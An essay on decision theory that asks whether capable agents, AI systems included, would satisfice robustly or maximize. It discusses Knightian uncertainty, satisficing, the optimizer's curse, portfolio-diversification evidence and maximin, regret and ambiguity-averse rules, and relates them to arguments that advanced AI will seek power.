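# Should capable agents in unpredictable worlds satisfice robustly or maximize?

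## The question, and what maximizing, satisficing and hedging mean

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they don't know for certain what their choices will lead to. On the standard account, a rational agent maximizes expected utility. The agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, weights the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest total. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon started a competing tradition by proposing that people and firms mostly look for an option that is good enough. Later writers in engineering and policy analysis also required the option to stay good enough even if the beliefs behind the choice turn out to be wrong.

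Is that good advice for an agent in a world it cannot predict? And would capable agents come to behave this way even without it? The answers matter for AI safety because some well-known arguments that advanced AI systems will seek power assume those systems are maximizers.

### One choice under a doubtful model

Suppose an agent must pick one of three policies. The result depends on which of three states the world is in, and the agent has a best guess at how likely each state is.

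| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Policy A | 100 | 20 | −50 | 69 |
| Policy B | 70 | 60 | 20 | 63 |
| Policy C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The expected value of A is 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × (−50) = 69. The same calculation gives 63 for B and 40 for C. An expected utility maximizer uses one probability distribution and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, so it picks A. Utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome. It needn't track money, since a second million usually adds less to a life than the first, and it needn't be selfish. The payoffs in the table are utilities, so expected value and expected utility are the same here.

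If the probabilities are reliable, A is hard to fault. But suppose the true chance of state 1 is 0.6, with state 2 still twice as likely as state 3. Then A is worth about 58.7 and B about 60.7. B is worth more than A whenever the chance of state 1 is below 0.625, so an error of eight percentage points is enough to make the maximizer choose the wrong policy. An error that large is unlikely for a coin or a roulette wheel, but an estimate of a new technology's effect on an economy would be remarkably good if it came within eight points.

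### How little an agent can know

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where the probabilities are known, from "true uncertainty", where they aren't. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned this into a textbook scheme with three cases. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, it leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

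That last category is broad. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical study of decision rules for long-term policy, describes a finer scale that W. E. Walker and colleagues proposed in 2003. Statistical uncertainty is at the top, just below certainty, and is roughly what Luce and Raiffa call risk. Scenario uncertainty comes next, where an analyst can describe a range of outcomes but doesn't understand the mechanisms well enough to put a probability on any of them. In recognized ignorance, even the basis for writing scenarios is weak. Total uncertainty is at the bottom, where we do not even know that we do not know.

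The payoff table shows how risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness differ. Under risk, the table has a row of correct probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not single out one probability distribution, so the row is blank, or holds ranges or several rival sets of numbers. Unawareness is worse because the agent has failed to conceive of a possibility that matters, so the table lacks a column and nothing in it reveals the gap. Policy C, for example, might pay −200 in a fourth state that no one thought of, even though it looks perfectly safe because it pays 40 in each of the three listed states.

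The vocabulary is not settled. *Satisficing*, a survey of sixty years of research by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), uses "ambiguity" for the blank row and keeps "uncertainty" for the missing column. It adds intractability, where the agent has all the facts and still can't work out the best option. Chess, with roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, is the usual example. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms in 1954, did not think the theory covered every problem. According to the survey, his example of an exception was planning a picnic, where things can happen that nobody could have listed beforehand.

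Not knowing the probabilities affects how people choose. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, imagined two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people offered $100 for drawing a red ball choose the urn with the known mix, and they choose it again when offered $100 for drawing a black ball. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half, and someone who prefers it for black must think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to one.

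His better-known version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also wins under both bets, most people switch and prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Yellow pays the same under both bets, so by Savage's axioms it shouldn't affect the choice.

Ellsberg (1961) argues in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that such people cannot be maximizing expected utility for any set of probabilities, yet their behavior is deliberate and orderly. Many of them act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates imply. Savage himself chose this way when Ellsberg presented him with the bets. This is evidence of how thoughtful people choose among hypothetical bets, but it leaves open whether they choose well. It is also not evidence of satisficing, because the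 bets all have the same best and worst prizes, and nobody sets a standard and stops when an option meets it.

### Three uses of "satisficing"

Satisficing means accepting an option because it meets a set standard, called the threshold or aspiration level, whether or not it is the best option. Three groups of writers have used this idea in rather different ways.

Simon meant satisficing as a way of searching. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer that meets his price. He raises that price if good offers are easy to find and lowers it if they aren't. Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later.

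Simon anticipated the objection that even if $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory prices, a rational seller would want the $25,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. In Simon's later work, a firm with several acceptable options available at once chooses the best of those it knows about. Artinger and colleagues similarly report that participants in search experiments generally end up with the best of the options they have looked at. This kind of satisficer stops searching early but still takes the best offer available to him.

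A satisficer who sets the right threshold can even be maximizing. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best threshold for the house seller. On any day, it equals the price the seller can expect if he keeps the house and sets his later thresholds optimally. To calculate it, he would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers, which is why Simon thought real sellers start high and adjust by feel. The "secretary problem" has a similar solution. An employer sees candidates in random order, can't call anyone back, and wants the very best. The optimal method is to look at the first 37 percent without hiring, then take the first candidate who beats all of those.

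So we can tell little about what kind of agent it is from when it stops searching, as the philosopher David Schmidtz points out in *Rationality within Reason* (1992). A satisficer stops because what she has is good enough. An optimizer who counts the cost of searching stops when the chance of finding something better, times the gain from finding it, falls below that cost. Say another week on the market costs the seller $250 and gives him a 10 percent chance of an extra $2,000. The expected gain is $200, which is less than the cost, so he sells. A satisficer with the right threshold would sell on the same day, but for a different reason and with much less information.

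Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators study satisficing as a family of heuristics, simple decision procedures that use limited information. In one of their examples, a study of used-car dealers that Artinger and colleagues describe, nearly all the dealers start with a high price, hold it for a fixed period, then cut it by a set amount until the car sells. This procedure still involves a threshold. But "satisficing" has also come to mean any decision method that doesn't optimize. Artinger and colleagues could not find this usage in Simon's early papers and trace it to his work of the late 1970s. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said that one can satisfice by finding the optimal solution to a simplified version of the world. On that definition, an agent that maximizes on a crude model is also satisficing. The claim that capable agents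 will satisfice is then true but uninteresting, because practically everyone does. It has content only if satisficing involves a threshold.

The philosopher Michael Slote took satisficing further than Simon had. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), he asks the reader to imagine a mid-afternoon at work, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. You had a good lunch, you aren't on a diet, and you're not worried about dinner. You would enjoy a candy bar, but you don't take one because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks this isn't irrational, even though the better option is free, certain and within reach.

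A critic can reply that someone who passes up a snack doesn't really consider it a good. Slote therefore adds the example of a fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish and asks for enough money to live comfortably. The hero knows he could have more and would be better off with it, but he sticks to his request when asked whether he is sure. Perhaps he fears that great wealth would corrupt him, in which case he is still seeking what is best for himself. Slote accepts that some wishers are like this but denies that all of them must be.

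that this is enough, such a wisher might say, and mean nothing more by it. Slote's claim is about what reason permits: he grants that maximizing isn't irrational either. And uncertainty plays no part in it, since the wisher knows exactly what he is giving up. If Slote is right, satisficing is allowed in a perfectly predictable world, which gives no reason to expect more of it in an unpredictable one.

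### How the properties come apart

Robustness is the extent to which a plan still performs acceptably when the agent's model or beliefs are wrong. Hedging is giving up some average return so that outcomes vary less across possible conditions. People who recommend robustness or hedging often also recommend satisficing, but an agent can satisfice, hedge or choose a robust plan without doing the other two.

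Suppose an agent wants an expected value of at least 60, considers the policies in alphabetical order, and stops at A, which is worth 69. It has satisficed, but it will lose 50 if state 3 occurs. Simon's 1955 rule was stricter because it applied the threshold to every possible outcome of an action, not to the expected value. With a threshold of 20, that rule excludes A and leaves B and C. Mogensen and Thorstad call an option satisfactory relative to a particular context, such as one state or one probability distribution, and robustly satisfactory when it is good enough across a suitably wide range of contexts. They see no strict logical link between robustness and satisficing. Robust satisficing combines the two by choosing the option that stays above the threshold under the widest range of possibilities.

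A maximizer can choose a robust policy without satisficing. If we add a policy D that yields 110, 70 and 45 in the three states, its expected value is 95.5, and a maximizer chooses it without consulting any threshold. D also beats the other three policies in every state, so it is still the best choice if the probabilities are wrong. Real problems rarely offer such a policy, but when they do, the maximizer gets robustness without giving up any expected value.

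A maximizer can also hedge. If the payoffs are money, the agent starts with 100, and its utility is the logarithm of its final wealth, then each doubling of wealth is worth the same to it. Expected utility is about 5.06 for A, 5.09 for B and 4.94 for C. The agent therefore maximizes expected utility by picking B, which gives up 6 units of average money for a narrower spread of results.

Hedging does not guarantee robustness either, because a hedge can depend on a faulty model of the risks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled risky mortgages so that a few defaults would not ruin the whole pool. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) point out in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that sellers passed off many of these pools as high-quality assets by assuming that defaults were uncorrelated, when nobody knew the correlations.

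### The argument under test

The case for expecting capable agents to satisfice robustly runs in five steps.

1. Capable agents still face worlds they cannot model well.
2. In such worlds, maximizing on the best available model does worse than robust satisficing.
3. Reflection, competition or training favours whatever does better.
4. So capable agents converge on robust, hedged, satisficing policies.
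5. So arguments that assume maximizers lose force.

Step 1 depends on the source of the difficulty. If agents satisfice because they can't compute enough, then a more capable agent should satisfice less. Schwartz and colleagues take Simon to mean that an ideal human with unlimited capacity should maximize and everyone else should satisfice. (Simon's paper mentions limits on knowledge as well as on computation, so this reading is a little narrow.) Schwartz and colleagues base their own case on limits in the available information, which no amount of processing power would remove. The argument needs something like their view to show that even very capable agents should satisfice.

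Step 2 depends on the environment and on how one scores policies. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing is typically inferior under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty or intractability, so evidence from casinos and evidence from start-ups may conflict even if both are right. Scoring matters too, as A and B show. If the best-guess probabilities are right, A has the higher average payoff, 69 to 63, but B is certain to yield at least 20, while A has a 90 percent chance of doing so. Judging policies by how often they clear a threshold therefore already somewhat favours the satisficer.

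The three processes in Step 3 needn't favour the same thing. An agent that reflects responds to reasons, a market or an ecosystem keeps whatever survives and multiplies, and a training process strengthens whatever earns a high score. There is also pressure in the opposite direction. According to coherence arguments, others can exploit an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility, so capable agents will come to obey those axioms. Step 4 combines properties that can occur separately. For example, if a bird spreads its eggs over several nests, that is evidence for hedging but doesn't show whether the bird has a threshold.

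The main target of step 5 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. The step works only if that claim depends on maximizing, but an agent that wants to be very sure of reaching a modest threshold may also have uses for resources.

The argument also moves from "should" to "will". Schwartz and colleagues distinguish normative accounts of decision making, which set a standard, from descriptive accounts, which report what people do, and prescriptive accounts, which offer workable procedures to people who fall short of the standard. They defend robust satisficing as a norm and say that it does not describe what decision makers typically do, "at least not yet". Steps 1 and 2, even if true, support only that norm. Any prediction has to come from step 3, which could fail even if the norm is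 sound, because a training process that scores a system on average reward in a familiar environment will favour policy A, however unwise A would be in other environments.

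## What stays unpredictable for a capable agent, and how a wrong model harms a maximizer

A more capable agent can gather more data, fit better models and compute faster, so it could predict some of what we can't. The case for robust satisficing depends on some ignorance remaining despite these improvements, and on that ignorance harming maximizers more than other agents.

### What capability buys

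In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points drift apart exponentially. An initial error e grows to about e × exp(λt) after time t, where the rate λ depends on the system. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of at most E, the forecast stays useful until t = (1/λ) × ln(E/e). Each extra day of forecast therefore requires the initial measurements to be more precise by the same factor. If errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further requires measurements 32 times as precise, and forecasting thirty days further requires measurements about 33,000 times as precise.

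How much this matters depends on λ. In *Is the Solar System Stable?*, Laskar (2013) estimates that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to 150 metres in ten million years, but to 150 million kilometres in a hundred million years. Errors that grow this slowly don't matter to plans for the next century. Weather is much harder to predict. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks.

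That limit may be too low. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted the starting conditions of the weather model GraphCast to fit the weather that followed, and its forecasts then kept some skill for over 30 days. Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the later weather, but the result is a reason not to assume the familiar limit is fixed.

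Chaos also supports the case for satisficing less than it first seems. Someone who can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next March may still know very well how often it rains in March. This is a case of risk, where the probabilities are known, and expected utility theory was designed for such cases.

Other agents are a different obstacle because they may have reasons to be unpredictable. In one simple game, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A clever opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices, so the safe strategy is to toss the coin. Even a far more capable opponent then wins only half the time. Agents of equal ability also can't easily model each other, because a complete model of a rival would have to include the rival's model of the agent, which includes the agent's model of the rival, and so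 on. Greater capability doesn't obviously help, because rivals improve too. When a rival can invent a move that nobody has seen, even the odds are unknown, unlike in the coin game.

Greater capability relaxes computational limits more directly than any others. Some computational limits are permanent. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play at chess on an n-by-n board grows faster than any fixed power of n. But chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, so we can infer little about how good an approximate answer can be from a proof that the exact one is out of reach.

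This leaves unawareness, where the payoff table lacks a column for a possibility the agent hasn't thought of. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes John Kay and Mervyn King's example of the wheel. Before anyone had invented it, nobody could discuss the probability of its invention, because "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

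A capable agent can respond by adding a column for "something else" and estimating its probability from how often events have surprised it. But the agent also needs to know how well each policy would do in that column, and past surprises are a poor guide to that. More capable agents will think of more possibilities, but they will also act in newer circumstances, among other agents who are inventing things. It is therefore hard to say whether they will miss a smaller share of the important possibilities.

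### Surprises in reinforcement learning

Lehman and colleagues think that machine learning has largely ignored this problem, and they make the case through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each move from one state to another, and a reward at each step. The agent learns a policy, here a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of

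R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>R<sub>3</sub> + …

where R<sub>1</sub> is the next reward, R<sub>2</sub> the one after, and the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so the agent is practically indifferent to a disaster at that distance. Some algorithms maximize average reward instead, which removes the discounting, but researchers who use them often have to assume that no mistake is irrecoverable.

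Two further simplifications exclude surprises. Researchers usually assume that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in, and they divide its experience into separate episodes. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its task slightly sooner by wearing out its motors. The wear barely matters within one episode, but it adds up over the robot's life.

Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, for example by adding noise, training on families of tasks, or letting the probabilities vary within bounds. In each case, however, somebody has to specify in advance what may vary and by how much. Lehman and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the agent to the experimenter without solving it. In their example, an agent has learned from cap size and thickness which mushrooms are edible. When it meets an unfamiliar mushroom whose features fall among those of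 the edible ones, it interpolates from experience and eats it, though it should leave an unknown species alone.

They also suspect that optimizing against the listed risks can make the unlisted ones worse, because training rewards the agent for behaving as if the list were complete. An airplane with just enough fuel to reach its destination does slightly better on every normal flight but much worse on an abnormal one.

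Lehman and colleagues are making an argument about a formalism, and they report no experiment that measures how much harm the omission does. A system trained within a closed-world formalism may still behave cautiously in an open world, for example because its training data contains plenty of human advice about unfamiliar mushrooms. They grant that the failures of current models are "a moving target". They cite evolution as evidence that greater robustness is possible. Zebra mussels from Europe, for instance, thrived in the North American Great Lakes, which their ancestors had never encountered. But we hear about the invaders that succeed. The ecologists Williamson and Fitter proposed a rough rule of thumb in 1996 that only about one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Life as a whole persists under evolution while a great many species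 go extinct, but an individual agent can't survive that kind of failure.

Reinforcement learning can represent unknown states, at least in a limited way. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the agent a growing list of known states. When it reaches a state that isn't on the list, it adds the state, assigns it the average value of the states it already knows, and keeps learning. They prove a bound on the agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. For a fixed environment, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

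The proof depends on conditions that Lehman and colleagues would not accept. Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one, which makes the average a suitably optimistic first guess. They also assume that the environment doesn't change and that the agent returns safely to its starting point after every episode, so even the worst surprise ruins only one episode. Under those conditions an agent can learn from frequent surprises, but the proof offers little reassurance where the first surprise might leave the agent unable to continue.

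### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence of how quickly capability reduces uncertainty about ordinary events. The forecasting platform Metaculus matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead was down to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

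An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

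A third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. The superforecasters' current performance is extrapolated, since the institute last collected their predictions in 2024.

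So the case for satisficing shouldn't rest on the claim that AI systems forecast badly, which is out of date. Much of what looked like uncertainty in the world in 2025 was a weakness of the forecasters. But we can't tell how much more is predictable just because AI systems now match the best humans. Both might be near the limit of what can be predicted, or AI systems might keep improving beyond the human level.

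Tournament questions also differ from the ones an agent faces when it acts. Whoever writes a forecasting question has already thought of the event and listed the possible answers, so the tournaments can't measure unawareness. An agent filling in a payoff table also needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if it chooses each option. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges, because nobody yet knows how far the bots' success on traditional questions carries over to conditional ones.

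### The optimizer's curse

Suppose, then, that some error remains. Random errors can harm a maximizer even if they are as likely to be too high as too low, because it picks the option with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is often a sign of an error in that option's favor.

Imagine that every option has a true value of zero, and that the agent's estimates contain independent errors with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With two options and errors X and Y, the higher estimate is

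(X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y is normal with a variance of 2, and its absolute value averages 2/√π, so the second term averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. The agent therefore expects 0.56 on average but gets zero. With 10 options it expects 1.54, and with 100 it expects 2.51.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the options aren't equal, as long as each estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the average estimates. The paper also relates the bias to overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new data.

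A disappointed agent can still have chosen well. If the estimates are all equally reliable and the agent has no other reason to favour one option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, separates choosing a good option from estimating how good it is, and finds that the best correction depends on which of these is the aim. Taking the highest estimate works well for limiting the loss from a wrong choice.

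An agent makes worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the options it understands least have the largest overestimates. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the agent shrinks each estimate toward what experience with similar options would suggest before comparing them. If true values and errors are normally distributed, the weight on an estimate is the variance of true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error.

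Policies A and B from earlier have estimated values of 69 and 63. If policies of this kind have true values averaging 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the estimate has a standard error of 20 for A and 5 for B, then A's estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and B's gets 0.8. A's estimate shrinks to 53.8 and B's to 60.4, so the agent picks B. It is still maximizing expected value, but it now accounts for how little it knows about A.

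If the prior is right, this removes the curse, and the agent is on average neither disappointed nor pleasantly surprised. But a wrong prior can lead the agent to the same mistaken choice as before. Had it believed that the true values had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, it would have shrunk A only to 63.2 and B to 62.6, and still picked A. The Bayesian reply is correct, but it requires the agent to know how wrong its estimates tend to be, and an agent in an unfamiliar world often doesn't know this.

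More search can then lead to worse outcomes, not only greater disappointment. Suppose the options' true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The agent's estimates are exact, except that for one option in a thousand a fault sets the estimate to 100, whatever the option's true value. The agent has never considered this fault.

| Options examined | Average true value of the winner, no fault | Average true value of the winner, with the fault |
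|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

Searching more options helps the agent up to about a hundred. Beyond that, it increasingly picks options it overestimates instead of good ones, and with 10,000 options it almost always picks an overestimated one that is no better than average. Its estimates are just as accurate as before, but a larger search is more likely to turn up the options they get badly wrong.

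### Equal weights against optimized ones

Investing is a good place to test for this effect, because the theory of the best portfolio is well developed and there are decades of price data. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, tests the textbook method, mean-variance optimization, against putting an equal share of the money in each asset. Mean-variance optimization picks the mix of assets with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. With 25 assets, it requires estimates of 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, while the equal split requires none.

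They compared the equal-weight rule with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. They chose each model's portfolio using only the preceding 60 or 120 months of returns, recorded what it earned in the following month, then moved the window forward and repeated. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights on return relative to risk, on the riskless return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or on the amount of trading.

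On a set of US industry sectors, for example, the textbook method would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation) of 0.38 if it had been given the averages and covariances of the whole period in advance. Using only past data, it managed 0.08, while equal weights managed 0.19. Optimizing could therefore have done much better than equal weights, but estimation error more than wiped out the gain. From simulations with realistic US figures, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Nobody expects a stock market to stay the same for that long.

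Several of the study's 14 models shrank their estimates or restricted the portfolio to reduce estimation error. These didn't win consistently either, which counts against the Bayesian reply.

Later work has weakened the result. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the short windows, because five or ten years of returns are a poor guide to what an asset will earn. With longer samples, or with merely plausible assumptions about returns, their optimized portfolios beat equal weights. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, objected that the original design pushed the optimizer into extreme positions with very high turnover. In their tests, optimization often beat equal weights before trading costs, and simpler methods that adjusted gradually to changes in volatility did so even after high costs. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*,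 blended optimized portfolios with equal weights and found that the blend usually did better than either.

The result also depends on the assets. Most of those in the 2009 study were themselves broad portfolios of stocks, and DeMiguel and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting gives up less there than it would among individual shares. The study supports a narrower conclusion than "simple beats optimal": an optimizer that takes noisy estimates at face value can lose to a rule that ignores them. Many of the fixes published by 2009 were not careful enough to solve this problem.

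### When ignoring information helps

Throwing away data can improve a decision because prediction error has two sources, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain on average if one could repeat the estimate with many fresh samples. Variance is how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Apart from noise that nobody could predict, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A crude rule may be badly biased, but it hardly reacts to accidents in the data, so with little data its total error can be lower than that of a more complex rule.

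Suppose an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while the true average returns of different assets have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Estimating each asset's average from 120 months of data is unbiased but has a mean squared error of 25/120, or about 0.208. Using the group average for every asset, if it is known, gives a mean squared error of only 0.04, about a fifth as large. The separate estimates need 625 months of data to become as accurate.

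Psychologists have found the same pattern in everyday judgments. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) tested a rule called take-the-best on 20 data sets. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, someone using the rule checks clues in order of reliability and bases the guess on the first one that distinguishes the cities. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, fitted the known data slightly better, at 77 percent correct against 75. On new cases, take-the-best was correct 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent, although take-the-best used fewer than a third as many clues.

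But a rule that ignores information is rarely the best available. In the returns example, the right shrinkage gives each asset's own record a weight of about 0.16 and the group average the rest. This reduces the error to 0.034, lower than with either the crude guess or the separate estimates. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, proved that the take-the-best rule is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. Ordinary regression is at the other end of the scale, and a prior of intermediate strength did best in all their simulations. The gain over the crude rule can be small, as it is in the returns example, and an agent that misjudges how much to shrink may lose it.

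None of these winning rules is a satisficing rule. Equal weighting has no threshold for what counts as good enough, and neither does take-the-best, which stops looking for clues when one of them settles the comparison. These rules beat a maximizer that treats its point estimates as the truth, but a maximizer with better-calibrated estimates can often beat them.

An actual satisficer does better than a thorough maximizer when the estimates are faulty. If it takes the first option with an estimated value of at least 2, it examines about 42 options on average and gets a true value of about 2.27, no matter how many thousands more are available. The maximizer that searched all 10,000 got nothing. But a maximizer that stopped after 100 options would also get 2.27, and one that knew about the fault could discard every estimate of 100 and get 3.85. The satisficer therefore beats a thorough maximizer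 only while neither knows how the estimates fail.

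## Rules that guard against the worst case or the largest regret

An agent that distrusts its estimates can correct them or cut its search short. It can also change the quantity it maximizes so that errors in the estimates matter less. Statisticians and economists have proposed several ways of doing this, and the best policy in the payoff table depends on which of them the agent uses.

### Maximin and minimax regret

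Maximin uses no probabilities. The agent finds the worst result each option could have and picks the option whose worst result is best. If u(a, s) is the utility of option a in state s, it picks the a with the highest value of

min<sub>s</sub> u(a, s).

The worst results are −50 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C, so the worst-case rule picks C. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a version of this rule in the 1940s for choosing between statistical hypotheses. As Ben-Haim recounts in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), Wald thought that in most applications one could not even assume that a prior distribution exists.

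C's guarantee is expensive if state 1 occurs, because A would have paid 100. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, takes this into account. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a state and what the best option would have yielded there. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it minimizes

max<sub>s</sub> [max<sub>b</sub> u(b, s) − u(a, s)].

| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Regret in state 3 | Largest regret |
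|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Policy B | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Policy C | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

This time B wins. Regret also helps when some disaster would hit every option equally. If an earthquake would leave all three policies at −1,000, their worst results are the same and maximin can't separate them. Their regrets in the earthquake are all zero, so minimax regret still favors B. Policy analysts use regret for a similar reason. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study in which Robalino and Lempert scored taxes, subsidies and a combination of the two by their regret in many simulated futures, since raw results would mostly have shown how bad each future was.

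The drawback is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose we add a policy E that yields −20, −20 and 130. The best result in state 3 is now 130, so the largest regrets become 180 for A, 110 for B, 90 for C and 120 for E. Adding E makes the agent switch from B to C, even though it doesn't choose E.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Neither rule uses the agent's belief that state 1 is the likeliest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, allow the agent to keep some of that information by giving it a set P of probability distributions instead of one. It then picks the option with the highest value of

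min<sub>p∈P</sub> E<sub>p</sub>[u(a)],

where E<sub>p</sub> is the expected value under the distribution p. If P has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility. If P contains every distribution, it is maximin.

A simple way to build P is to give the best guess a weight of 1 − e and any other distribution a weight of e. In the worst case for A or B, all of e falls on state 3. A is then worth (1 − e) × 69 + e × (−50), or 69 − 119e, while B is worth 63 − 43e and C is always worth 40. A is best only if e is below about 0.08, which means the agent must trust its best guess almost completely. B is best when e is between about 0.08 and 0.53, and C is best above that.

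This rule fits the choices that Ellsberg observed. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a win is worth 100. It values a bet on red at 40, because the chance of red might be only 0.4, and a bet on black at 40 for the same reason. Either bet on the known urn is worth 50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. In expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. They required this only when the third option is equally good in every state. They also required that an agent indifferent between two options never mind tossing a coin to choose between them. In the unknown urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on gives an even chance of winning, whatever the mix of balls. They proved that an agent meets these axioms, together with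 some routine ones, if and only if it acts as though it uses the rule with some set P. The proof doesn't determine which set a sensible agent should have.

### An opponent that pays to distort the probabilities

A set of probability distributions has a sharp cutoff, so a distribution just inside it can determine the choice while one just outside has no effect. In 2001, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent removed this cutoff by borrowing from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems that engineers understand only roughly.

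The agent starts with a best guess q and imagines an opponent that can replace it with any distribution p. The opponent wants to lower the agent's expected utility, but it pays more the further it moves from q. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the value of an option as

min<sub>p</sub> {E<sub>p</sub>[u(a)] + θR(p‖q)}, where R(p‖q) = Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)].

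R is the relative entropy, which measures how far p is from q and is zero when they are the same. A high θ puts a large penalty on moving p away from q, so it represents an agent that trusts its best guess.

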